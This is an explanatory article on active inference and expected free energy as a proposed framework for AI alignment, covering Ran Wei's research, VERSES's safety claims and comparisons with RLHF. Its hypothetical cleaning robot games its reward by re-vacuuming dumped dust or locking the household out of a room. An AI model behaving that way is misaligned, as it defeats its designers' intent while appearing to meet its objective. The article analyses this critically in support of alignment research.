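# Ran Wei on active inference as a framework for AI alignment

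## Expected free energy and the argument to be tested

Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to minimize free energy, a measure of how poorly an agent's internal model fits its surroundings. Researchers in machine learning and robotics have taken it up as a possible alternative to reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes a numerical reward specified by its designer. In active inference, the designer instead specifies a preference distribution, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent should bring about. Some proponents think preference distributions are better suited to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Ran Wei, who has published on active inference, reinforcement learning and how machines learn goals from people, has results that bear directly on this claim, but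 draws much more guarded conclusions.

A cleaning robot illustrates the worry about rewards. Suppose an engineer who wants a clean floor gives the robot one point for every gram of dust it picks up. The robot can score higher by tipping out its dustbag and vacuuming up the same dust repeatedly, and a good enough planner will find that out without any malfunction. A more careful rule, such as a point for each square metre that is clean at six o'clock, has a similar problem, because the robot can also keep the floor clean by locking the household out of the room.

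### States, beliefs and rewards

Reinforcement learning and active inference researchers often describe the robot's situation with the same mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) defines a POMDP as having sets of states s, actions a and observations o, a starting distribution, and four other components. The transition rule P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. The observation rule P(o|s) gives the probability of each observation in each state. The reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees s itself. The cleaning robot, for example,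 must work out where the dust is from camera images.

What it works out is its belief, b(s): the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After taking action a and seeing a new observation o′, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o′|s′) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state, and the factor in front reweights it by how likely the new observation is in that state. The belief holds everything in the agent's history that matters for its next choice, so a policy can map beliefs to actions. A reinforcement learning agent seeks the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ,aₜ), the discounted sum of its rewards. In a POMDP, the Bayes-optimal policy does this while accounting for the agent's future belief updates. Wei's analysis assumes that the agent already knows all the rules of its POMDP, so it covers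 planning but not how an agent would learn those rules.

One more definition is needed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as P puts more probability where Q puts little. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense.

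### The two terms of expected free energy

An active inference agent gives each plan a score, its expected free energy (EFE), and picks the plan with the lowest. In its most common form the score is:

EFE(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o,a) ‖ Q(s|a))]

Here a stands for a sequence of actions. Q(s|a) is the agent's forecast of the states that would follow, and Q(s|o,a) is the belief it would hold about those states after also seeing observation o. P̃(o) is the preference distribution. Both expectations E are averages over Q(o|a), the agent's forecast of what it would observe.

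The first term contains the pragmatic value, E[log P̃(o)], which is high when the agent expects observations that are probable under the preference distribution. Minimizing EFE therefore pushes the agent towards preferred outcomes. The epistemic value, or information gain, is the expected KL divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its forecast before it. Because of the minus sign, a plan has lower EFE the more the agent expects to revise its beliefs, so the agent investigates things it is unsure about.

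A small example shows how the two terms can favour different actions. A robot faces a wall and assigns equal probability to the floor behind it being clean or dirty. Its preference distribution gives 0.6 to seeing a clean floor, 0.3 to seeing the wall and 0.1 to seeing a dirty floor. If it stays put, it will see the wall and learn nothing, for a score of −log 0.3, or about 1.20. If it turns round, the pragmatic part of the score is worse, about 1.41, because it has a 50% chance of seeing a dirty floor. But a reliable camera would show it whether the floor is clean, an information gain of log 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting this gives a total of about 0.71, which is lower than 1.20, so the robot turns round.

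If the engineer lowers the preferred probability of a dirty floor to 0.01 and raises that of a clean one to 0.69, turning round has an expected free energy of about 1.79, against 1.20 for facing the wall. A robot that looks only one step ahead therefore keeps facing the wall. The stronger preference against dirt makes it avoid finding out whether the floor is dirty. A longer plan that includes cleaning could give a different result. Still, the robot's choice can depend heavily on the exact numbers in the preference distribution, and somebody has to choose them.

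Minimizing variational free energy has a fairly standard justification in perception, because it approximates Bayes' rule when the exact calculation is too hard. The case for minimizing expected free energy (EFE) in planning is less secure. Wei observes that researchers have offered many justifications for it, and that the most widely accepted is still its intuitive appeal and its resemblance to variational free energy. Part of the appeal is that the terms for goal-seeking and curiosity are in the same units, so a designer can add them without having to choose a conversion factor. This two-term formula simplifies a more general definition, E[log Q(s|a) − log P̃(o,s)], in which preferences cover states and observations jointly. Wei shows that the two-term version is a lower bound on the general one. They are equal when the preferred distribution of states, given an observation, matches the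 belief the agent would actually form.

### From driver models to the 2024 paper

Wei's published work on active inference began with models of how people drive, developed at Texas A&M University with researchers at other universities and at Waymo, the self-driving car company. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated driver that follows the car ahead by minimizing a version of EFE. It updates its belief from things a real driver can see: the gap, the difference in speed, and how fast the image of the lead car is growing. It then scores possible accelerations and favours those with low EFE.

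The team estimated the model's preferred states from drone recordings of real traffic on a Chinese highway, rather than writing them by hand. They used 1,254 stretches of car-following, which averaged about 14 seconds each. The model predicted drivers' control of their cars significantly better than a standard rule-based model did. In three of four evaluations, it was about as accurate as neural networks that the team had trained to copy drivers.

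That is decent evidence that active inference can describe a narrow piece of human behaviour. The learned preference distribution is the one that best explains what drivers did, including their bad habits. As Wei and colleagues point out, the objective in such a model is the agent's own and may differ from any standard idea of good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane.

Two other papers from the Texas A&M period concern learning from demonstrations more generally. Active inference researchers usually specify an agent's world model in advance or let the agent learn it by interacting with an environment. In *World Model Learning From Demonstrations With Active Inference*, Wei, Garcia and colleagues instead tried to learn it from recorded driving. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement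 Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimated an expert's reward function together with the expert's own, possibly mistaken, model of the world. They found that the resulting policy was robust when they assumed beforehand that the expert's model was highly accurate.

By 2024 Wei had joined the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops AI software based on active inference. Its chief scientist is Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle. Wei was the sole author of the 2024 paper on value of information and presented it at the NeuroAI workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the paper, Wei takes EFE as given, examines how much reward an agent loses by following it, and finds that, under stated assumptions, EFE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. VERSES also lists Wei as one of fourteen authors on its paper about AXIOM, an active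 inference system that learns to play games.

Wei has since moved to Waymo, the affiliation listed in the May 2026 version of *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, which Wei co-wrote with Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026). In this study, two EFE-minimizing drivers approach a simplified intersection on crossing paths, each forecasting what the other will do. Priority rules and explicit signals made it more likely that the two would settle who goes first. However, when one driver broke the rules or sent a misleading signal, relying on those cues could cause a collision. An agent of this kind is careful when it knows it is uncertain, but it has no reason to gather more information when it is confident in a false expectation.

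Waymo (2026) also uses a driver model called ReD as a benchmark for how well a careful human would avoid a crash. ReD shares its framework with an earlier active inference model of driving. In this line of work, active inference describes people. Waymo compares its automated driver with the benchmark, which differs from using a preference distribution to give the automated driver its goals.

Outside these jobs Wei keeps a blog, LatentObservations, which also appears on Substack. According to a notice there, the contents are unrelated to any professional associations, so the posts shouldn't count as the views of VERSES or Waymo. The index, under the username ran-weii, runs from May 2023 to January 2026, apart from one dummy entry. It includes a post on EFE and reinforcement learning (September 2023), but the titles closest to alignment are mostly about reinforcement learning from human feedback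 (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs, and empowerment as a reward-free approach to human–AI collaboration. Wei cross-posted one of these, *Why do we need RLHF?* (2024), to the Alignment Forum to get comments from alignment researchers. It does not argue for active inference.

### The argument and who makes it

The case for active inference as a basis for alignment can draw on the properties that Wei analyses and on the claims that VERSES makes. Reconstructed from both, in wording that belongs to neither, it has four premises:

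1. Researchers can model agents, human and artificial, as minimizing EFE.
2. A preference distribution specifies a goal better than a hand-designed reward function does.
3. The information term gives an agent useful caution and exploration, without bonuses that a designer has to add by hand.
4. Designers can obtain suitable preference distributions from people.

The conclusion is that active inference is a better basis for alignment than reward maximization.

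It is easy, perhaps too easy, to grant that agents can be modelled this way. Wei cites the complete class theorem, an old result in statistics. On one reading of it, any set of choices is optimal under some prior beliefs, whatever the reward function. A framework flexible enough to fit every agent will also fit badly behaved ones. It matters more whether a preference distribution specifies goals better than a reward function does. If it is only a reward function in another notation, the engineer with the cleaning robot gains nothing by switching, and the argument has to rest on the information term and on learning preferences from people.

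VERSES comes closest to asserting the conclusion. Its *R&D Overview*, an undated web page, advertises the "intrinsic safety" of its agents and has a section titled "Achieving alignment versus maximizing reward". The company presents active inference there as a recipe for choosing objectives based on physics and information theory, and as a method that automatically balances exploration and exploitation. VERSES's *Smarter by Nature*, also undated, calls safety "an intrinsic part of our design" and emphasizes transparency, since Bayesian reasoning should make an agent's decisions easier to predict and audit.

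VERSES reports no experiment on either page that tests these safety claims. The transparency point has some force, because an auditor can read an explicit preference distribution, while nobody can read the weights of a large neural network in the same way. But seeing that a robot assigns 0.01 to a dirty floor does not show whether 0.01 is sensible. VERSES also holds that safe AI needs built-in governance in addition to the objective, and has worked on standards for it with the engineering body IEEE.

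Wei claims much less. The 2024 paper treats preferences and rewards as convertible into each other, without calling either one better. It does find a use for the information term, but Wei concludes that whoever specifies the agent has to set the balance between reward and information, through a temperature parameter (λ), whereas VERSES describes that balance as automatic. Wei has also tried learning people's preferences from driving data and has written about the difficulties of RLHF, without claiming that active inference removes them.

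The 2024 paper also draws no conclusion about alignment. In an online discussion of reward, Wei contrasted rewards that come from outside with the active inference picture, in which an agent's policy is part of its own model of the world. Wei wrote that how this picture relates to safety and alignment was something "I am still thinking about", and asked the other participants for their ideas.

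## Preference distributions compared with reward functions

If preference distributions are to specify goals better than reward functions do, as the second premise holds, the two have to differ in more than notation. Wei gives a formula that turns one into the other. Given a reward R(o) for each observation, set

P̃(o) = exp(λR(o)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(λR(o)) over all observations, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. The temperature parameter λ sets how steeply the probability rises with reward. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the agent's forecast gives the pragmatic value:

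E[log P̃(o)] = λE[R(o)] − log Z

Since log Z is the same for every plan and λ is positive, the plan with the highest pragmatic value also has the highest expected reward. Wei treats this as a routine step, assumes Z equals 1, and uses the result as the common reward when comparing the two kinds of agent.

The conversion also works in reverse, because log P̃(o) is a reward function. The robot facing the wall had preferences of 0.6 for a clean floor, 0.3 for the wall and 0.1 for a dirty floor, which convert to rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Lowering the preference for a dirty floor to 0.01 lowers its reward to −4.61. If an engineer makes the preferred probability rise exponentially with the grams of dust collected, the robot will tip out its dustbag as before.

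The main objection from reinforcement learning is that the designer still has to choose R. Some active inference researchers agree. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write that specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They add that the active inference literature has hardly discussed how designers should specify this distribution.

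Writing preferences as a distribution might still help a designer to think. Someone who has to write down a distribution over daily dust will probably ask how much dust a house normally produces, and might choose a bell curve centred on 20 grams with a standard deviation of 5. A robot that collects 500 grams by recycling the same dust would then score very badly. But the designer could have written the same preference as a reward, −(x − 20)²/50 for x grams. Both forms are unsafe, because on a day when the house has only 2 grams of dust, the robot does best by tipping out another 18 and vacuuming them up.

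Giving an outcome a preference probability of zero is equivalent to giving it a reward of minus infinity. Any plan with any chance of that outcome gets the worst possible score, and if every plan has some chance of it, the agent cannot rank them.

### Matching a distribution

Defenders of preference distributions can reply that pragmatic value is only one part of expected free energy (EFE), and that the full objective does something different from maximizing reward. Seeing this takes a short derivation. The entropy of a distribution, H[P] = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x), measures how spread out it is, and is zero when one outcome is certain. By Bayes' rule,

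Q(s|o,a) / Q(s|a) = P(o|s) / Q(o|a)

The information gain is the average logarithm of the left-hand side, so it must also be the average logarithm of the right-hand side:

information gain = H[Q(o|a)] − E[H[P(o|s)]]

Putting this into the formula for EFE gives

EFE(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − H[Q(o|a)] + E[H[P(o|s)]]

= KL(Q(o|a) ‖ P̃(o)) + E[H[P(o|s)]]

Active inference researchers call the KL divergence "risk" and the remaining term "ambiguity". Risk is the distance from the observations the agent predicts to the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is the noise the agent would expect in its observations even if it knew the true state. The robot at the wall has a reliable camera with no such noise, so its whole score is risk. That risk is 1.20 for staying put and 0.71 for turning round, the same totals as before.

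An agent that minimizes risk tries to make its forecast match the preference distribution, rather than make the most preferred outcome as likely as possible. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, A and B, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent observes the outcome perfectly. Plan 1 always produces A. Plan 2 produces A 80% of the time and B otherwise. The last row of the table shows what happens when the designer sharpens the preferences by setting λ = 3, which cubes each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

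| Preferences for A and B | Score | Plan 1 (always A) | Plan 2 (A 80% of the time) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | Expected log P̃ (higher is better) | −0.223 | −0.500 | Plan 1 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Risk (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0 | Plan 2 |
| 0.985, 0.015 | Risk (lower is better) | 0.016 | 0.347 | Plan 1 |

With the original preferences, the matching agent produces B, the worse outcome, one time in five, although it could produce A every time. With these two plans, the agent switches to always producing A at a λ of about 1.8, where the preference for A is about 0.92. If it had a plan for every possible mixture of A and B, it would match the preferences exactly and would still produce B about 1.5% of the time at λ = 3.

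Producing B on a schedule wouldn't be enough either. A plan that gives A four times and then B, with certainty, has a total risk of 2.50 over the five steps, against 1.12 for always producing A and zero for randomising each step in the preferred proportions. Risk compares the preferences with the agent's forecast at each step, so a matching agent favours plans whose outcome it can't predict with certainty.

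A designer therefore has to read the numbers in a preference distribution as target frequencies. An engineer who assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B to mean that A is four times as good is asking for B to happen a fifth of the time. That may be acceptable if B is vacuuming the hall before the kitchen, but not if B is knocking over a child.

Sharpening the preferences fixes the example, but a designer who switches to preference distributions must then choose the sharpness, λ, because the reward function alone doesn't determine it. Wei describes λ as the amount of dispersion the designer allows around the best behaviour, or as the tightness of a soft constraint. When the agent observes the state directly, its objective is proportional to expected reward plus 1/λ times the entropy of the next state. In partially observed problems, λ also weighs reward against information.

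Matching a distribution is the right aim for some jobs. A simulated driver, like those in Wei's earlier work, should brake late about as often as real drivers do. But a designer who wants a machine to do something well usually doesn't want it to produce worse outcomes a set share of the time.

### When matching becomes maximizing

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent maximises reward. They also use a Boltzmann distribution, but over states instead of observations, and let λ (which they write as β) grow without limit. In that limit, the preference distribution puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward. They proved that the sequence of actions with the lowest EFE then also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks the one with the widest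 spread of future states, after a penalty for noisy observations.

Even the best fixed sequence of actions can still fall short of optimal behavior, because a good plan can depend on what happens along the way. For example, suppose a robot has two moves to reach a charger. It can take a lift that stops at random on one of two floors, each of which requires a different second move to reach a charger. Or it can take a corridor that leads to a charger 60% of the time, whatever it does next. Any fixed sequence that starts with the lift succeeds at most half the time, so a planner that compares fixed sequences chooses the corridor. If the planner instead takes into account that the robot will see which floor it is on before its second move, it chooses the lift, and the robot always reaches a charger.

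The standard active inference scheme compares fixed sequences of actions. Da Costa and colleagues showed that it is guaranteed to be optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead. A more recent recursive scheme, "sophisticated inference", works backwards from the last step and assumes the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. In the limit of large λ, this scheme coincides with backward induction, a classic method for maximizing reward, and is optimal over any finite number of steps. The results extend to POMDPs if the agent knows the transition probabilities and computes its beliefs exactly. In practice, sophisticated inference usually approximates those beliefs, so how much reward it obtains depends on how good the approximation is.

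This helps anyone who wants to use active inference on ordinary tasks, but it weakens the case that preference distributions are a better kind of goal. As the preferences become sharper, the agent approaches a reward maximizer, and the designer faces all the familiar problems of choosing R. With softer preferences, the agent behaves differently, partly by accepting outcomes the designer ranked lower.

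Da Costa and colleagues question whether reward maximization is the right account of intelligent behaviour, and point to evidence that people also explore and keep their options open. Because this evidence is about how people decide, it doesn't show which objective is safer to give to a machine.

### Soft and hard preferences in a grid world

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the shape of the preference distribution matters. Their agents had to get from the top left to the bottom right of a 3×3 grid in four moves. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what each move did. Six of the 256 possible four-move sequences reach the goal.

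Some agents had "hard" preferences, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" preferences, which spread it according to distance from that square. The team also varied what they call goal shaping. Agents with shaping had a separate preference distribution for each step, which marked out a route, while the others used a single distribution, centred on the final goal, at every step. The team trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

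Agents with hard preferences and shaping did best, and all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and shaping took longer to learn and still failed occasionally afterwards. Without shaping, both kinds learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering to at least 60% in most episodes. Of the two, those with soft preferences did slightly better. The unshaped agents found all six routes and learned more about what their moves did, while the shaped agents largely stuck to one route. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make unshaped agents more robust if something blocked a path, though they did not test it.

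The best agents did well because someone had worked out the route for them. Torresan and colleagues compare soft and hard preferences to dense and sparse rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning.

The experiment also revealed a problem caused by matching forecasts to preferences. Agents without shaping came to give some failing plans a better EFE than the plans that reached the goal. They had rarely tried these failing plans, so their forecasts of where the plans led were very spread out. A spread-out forecast is closer, in KL divergence, to a sharp preference than a confident forecast of the wrong square is.

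For example, suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares, at every step. A correct route passes through three other squares, at a risk of 4.61 each, before reaching the goal at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. Now suppose the agent gives each of the nine squares equal probability at every step of an untried plan. That plan has a risk of only 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total, so the agent rates it well above the correct route. An agent that maximized expected log P̃ with the same preferences would score the correct route at −13.9 and the untried plan at −16.4, and would choose the correct route.

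Two other features of the agents limited the damage. The agents also score each plan by its variational free energy, which was high for the unfamiliar plans, and they choose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommend it. Torresan and colleagues also see a benefit in the effect, because it pushes agents to try neglected plans and learn where they lead. Such exploration is harmless on an empty grid but less welcome in a machine that could break something in the process.

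### Goals in language models and game-playing agents

The contrast between matching and maximizing also overstates how far current practice is from the active inference proposal. In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) doesn't simply maximize reward. A developer starts with a language model π₀, which gives each possible text x a probability π₀(x), and trains a new model π to maximize

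E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The reward r(x) comes from a model of people's judgements, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Now define a target distribution, with Z again making the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The last term is constant, so training minimizes the KL divergence from the new model to the target. In Bayesian terms, π₀ is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and π* is the updated belief. The target is a Boltzmann distribution weighted by π₀, with 1/β in place of λ.

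For example, suppose the original model gives a careful answer 10% of the time and a glib one 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the careful answer and 0 for the glib one. With β = 0.5, the ideal result of training still gives the glib answer 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the careful one more than 99.9% of the time. The result depends heavily on β, which the developer has to choose, as with λ.

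Without the penalty, the ideal model would always produce its highest-scoring text. One view is that a range of good answers is part of what people want from a language model, so a target distribution is the natural way to describe the goal. The opposing view is that a model should give the best answer it can, and that developers who want variety should include it in the reward. On that view, the penalty is a practical way to keep the model close to texts for which the learned reward is still accurate. Developers can also drop the penalty and control the size of each training update instead, which returns them to plain reward maximization.

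RLHF's target distribution is over the model's own outputs, whereas an active inference agent's preferences are over what it will observe in the world. RLHF's objective also has no term for information gain. Still, RLHF is a widely used example of training AI systems to match a target distribution, and it gets that target from a reward function.

VERSES's own game-playing agent gets its goal from a reward as well. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. At each step it receives an image and the game's reward, and it learns a model of how objects move, how they interact and when they bring rewards or penalties. It then picks the plan with the lowest EFE, in which the pragmatic part depends on the reward its model predicts. Nobody wrote a preference distribution over outcomes for each game. Torresan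 and colleagues note that researchers who scale up active inference commonly treat the reward as one of the agent's observations and mark high values as preferred.

The agent learns quickly. In six of ten games, its average score was higher than those of two strong reinforcement learning systems. It tied with the better of them in two games and did worse than both in the other two. Its performance probably comes mostly from the way it models objects, since removing the information term from its planning raised the average score in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that the term can lead the agent into informative situations where it loses points.

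The agent's use of reward fits the view of Wei, who co-wrote the paper, that preferences and rewards can be converted into each other. It also means that if a game gave points for the wrong thing, the agent would learn to predict those points and plan to collect them.

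## Where the information-seeking term comes from and what it is worth

Preference distributions are largely reward functions in another notation, so much of the case for active inference depends on the third premise, that the information term makes an agent explore and check its surroundings without a bonus added by hand. Reinforcement learning researchers add such bonuses and usually defend them by showing that they work. Active inference researchers hold that the drive to learn follows from the same principle that governs perception, which is a large part of what they mean when they call the framework principled.

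### Attempts to derive the term

When EFE first appeared, around 2015, the argument for it was short: agents that minimize free energy should choose the actions they expect to lead to the least of it. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley checked this argument in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). For perception, free energy is

F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − E[log P(o|s)]

where P(s) is the agent's belief before it sees o and Q(s) is its belief afterwards. The KL divergence is a cost, so the agent changes its mind only as far as it must to explain what it saw.

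To extend this into the future, Millidge and colleagues kept both terms, made them depend on a plan, and averaged over the observations the agent expects. The KL divergence then becomes the information gain, but it is still a cost. An agent that minimized this "free energy of the future" would count learning against a plan, whereas EFE counts it in the plan's favour. In their general forms, the two differ by one substitution:

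Free energy of the future = E[log Q(s|o,a) − log P̃(o,s)]

EFE = E[log Q(s|a) − log P̃(o,s)]

The first minus the second equals the information gain. So the agent's curiosity comes from using the forecast Q(s|a) instead of the updated belief Q(s|o,a), which a direct extension would use. That choice needs a separate justification.

Looking back in 2024 on several years of work on the question, Millidge concluded that standard Bayesian inference does not yield EFE, and that earlier derivations were either wrong or assumed what they set out to show. In his view, an agent seeks information when it has to match a desired distribution, not when it simply maximizes utility. He sees no practical advantage in EFE over adding an exploration bonus to a reinforcement learning algorithm, though he thinks Bayesian methods for handling uncertainty could still be useful for alignment.

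Wei also called the origin of EFE an unsolved question, in a blog post of September 2023. The best rationale Wei had found came from a reinforcement learning method called Aligned Latent Models, whose developers were probably not trying to justify active inference at all. An agent of this kind compresses its observations into an internal state z. An encoder E gives the probability of z after a new observation, and a model M predicts z without it. A single objective trains the encoder, the model and the policy together. It is a lower bound on the log probability of following a good trajectory, and each step contributes

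log R(o) + log E(z) − log M(z)

The first part looks like pragmatic value and the rest like information gain. Wei liked that perception and action serve one goal here, but warned that the resemblance depends on which distributions the designer picks and would probably disappear with other choices.

The resemblance is also weaker than it looks. The derivation averages over internal states drawn from M, and the average of log E − log M under M is −KL(M ‖ E), which is never above zero. Suppose M gives two internal states equal probability and the observation moves the encoder to 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging under E would give an information gain of 0.37, but averaging under M gives a penalty of 0.51. The agent does best on this term when observations never change what it already predicted. Millidge and colleagues found the same problem with the sign.

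Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the name "expected free energy" (EFE) for several formulas. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) looked for a single definition that would yield the four common versions. Defining EFE by its risk over observations yields all four, including the one with information gain, but they found no rigorous justification for that definition in the literature. Defining EFE by its risk over hidden states has a justification but does not yield the information-gain version.

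They also found that preferences over observations can conflict with preferences over states. For example, a designer might want a camera to report "clean" 80% of the time, when it correctly reports whether the floor is clean only 60% of the time. Even if the floor were certain to be clean, the camera would report "clean" only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. Agents that use only one kind of preference avoid the problem, and ordinary implementations run without trouble.

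Karl Friston and colleagues have tried a different route, through statistical physics. According to a later version of Champion and colleagues' paper, this unifies the formulas for systems with almost no random fluctuations, which sense their surroundings with minimal uncertainty. It does not cover the general POMDP, where observations are noisy and seeking information matters most. Wei adds that the derivation assumes future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that nobody has established whether real environments meet this assumption.

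De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology gave the most direct reply to Millidge in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025). They proved that minimizing ordinary variational free energy does produce EFE-based planning if the agent's model contains three extra factors, called epistemic priors. The first favours plans that keep many future states open, the second favours states that give clear observations, and the third favours observations that teach the agent about the fixed parameters of its model. The resulting objective is the EFE of the plans plus a penalty for changing beliefs. In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025), Nuijten and Lukashchuk rewrote this objective as standard inference with added entropy terms. They found that two of the three priors partly cancel, so a single prior can replace them.

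These results show that one quantity can govern both perception and planning, which makes the theory tidier, but they don't show why an agent should have those priors. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) acknowledge in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, a reworked version of the 2025 paper, that they constructed the priors to yield EFE, not to express what an agent would intuitively believe beforehand. The priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still computing, so the agent has to search for a self-consistent solution.

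Researchers can also choose how to build the preferences into the agent's model. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) attaches them to observations. It calls this "a convention rather than a consequence of the framework" and says it leaves the information term unchanged. The paper concerns linear models with Gaussian noise, which engineers use widely for control. If the noise in such a model is constant, every plan has the same information gain, so the term does not affect what the agent does.

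A designer can have good reasons to include an information-seeking term even if nobody has derived it from first principles. Wei's 2024 paper examines one possible reason, that the term may help the agent collect more reward.

### What the information bonus makes up for

Wei begins by describing both kinds of agent as planners over beliefs. This turns a POMDP into a "belief MDP", a decision process whose states are the agent's possible beliefs. A Bayes-optimal planner expects each possible observation to lead to a different updated belief, and it can plan a different action for each. A standard EFE planner instead moves its belief forward using only the transition rule:

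b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

This is open-loop planning, which ignores the fact that future observations will change the agent's beliefs. The agent does still observe and update once it acts. It just doesn't count on this when it plans. What it has in compensation is a bonus, the information gain IG, added to its expected reward at every step:

R_EFE(b,a) = Σₛ b(s)R(s,a) + IG(b,a)

Wei then needs to measure how much open-loop planning loses. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined the value of information as what a decision maker would pay a clairvoyant to remove their uncertainty. Wei uses a version extended to imperfect observations and many steps, defined as the value of planning with future updates minus the value of open-loop planning for the same rewards. It is never negative, since a planner that expects information can always ignore it. Wei also proves that the advantage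 of the Bayes-optimal belief transitions at any step is at most R_max √(2 IG)/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward. An agent that would learn little from observations therefore loses little by planning without them.

This suggests using information gain as a stand-in for the value that the open-loop planner leaves out. The main theorem compares an open-loop planner with and without the bonus. Writing J for the expected discounted reward of each policy, it gives

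J(Bayes-optimal) − J(open-loop) ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + (C+1)γR_max ε_IG/(1−γ)²

J(Bayes-optimal) − J(EFE) ≤ ε_π/(1−γ) + (C+1)γR_max ε_IG/(1−γ)² − (C+1)ε_IG/(1−γ)

Here ε_IG is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. C is an upper bound on how much more often the other agents reach any situation than the Bayes-optimal agent does, and ε_π measures how poorly the open-loop agent rates the Bayes-optimal agent's choices. The bound for EFE is lower by (C+1)ε_IG/(1−γ), and Wei concludes from this that EFE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

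With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the information part of the bound is only about 1% lower for EFE, at 9,800(C+1)ε_IG, than for the open-loop planner, at 9,900(C+1)ε_IG. A lower upper bound also doesn't show that EFE does better, because the actual quantity being bounded could still be larger for EFE.

With these numbers, the bounds, which Wei describes as conservative, don't rule anything out. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, an agent's discounted total lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can fall short of another by more than 200. C is at least 1 and, under the theorem's assumptions, ε_IG is at least 2, so both bounds are above 39,000.

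That assumption about information is demanding, because it requires every step to have an expected information gain of at least 2 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). An agent can't learn more than log n nats about which of n states it is in, so there must be at least eight possible states, and for the same reason at least eight possible observations. The agent also has to keep learning at this rate. A robot looking for a lost key in one of 1,000 fixed places has only 6.9 nats to learn in total, so it could satisfy the assumption for at most three steps. Wei adopts the assumption partly for mathematical convenience, and argues that it describes a harder case than usual, because in many real problems the uncertainty soon disappears and all three policies behave alike.

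The result also depends on two other assumptions. One is that the designer has set the preferences so that the agent gains more in reward from an observation than it loses in information left to collect. The other is that EFE's ratings of the Bayes-optimal agent's choices are no worse than the open-loop planner's. Wei considers this reasonable because both EFE and Bayes-optimal agents seek information, but the assumption already contains part of what a sceptic would want proved.

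The analysis is most useful for explaining the bonus's purpose. A Bayes-optimal reward maximizer needs no extra term because it already seeks information whenever that will help it get more reward. EFE needs the bonus because its standard planner does not account for future learning. Exact Bayes-optimal planning usually requires too much computation, so a simpler substitute is useful, but reinforcement learning researchers have long had their own. Wei mentions a 1996 robot navigation method that switches to exploring when the robot becomes too uncertain about its location.

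### Paying for a clue

A small example shows when the substitute works. A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives −1. Before choosing, the agent can buy a perfect clue for 0.1. Opening a door ends the game and reveals nothing, so only the clue provides information.

A Bayes-optimal agent buys the clue, because it will then choose the right door and finish with 0.9, compared with an average of 0 for guessing. An open-loop planner expects to be as uncertain after seeing the clue as before, so it values buying at −0.1 and guesses instead.

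EFE adds the information gain, which is log 2, or about 0.693. Wei shows that this bonus is divided by the temperature parameter λ when the score is in units of reward. Buying the clue therefore scores −0.1 + 0.693/λ. If λ is below 6.93, the bonus corrects the mistake, and the agent buys the clue, updates its belief as usual and opens the right door.

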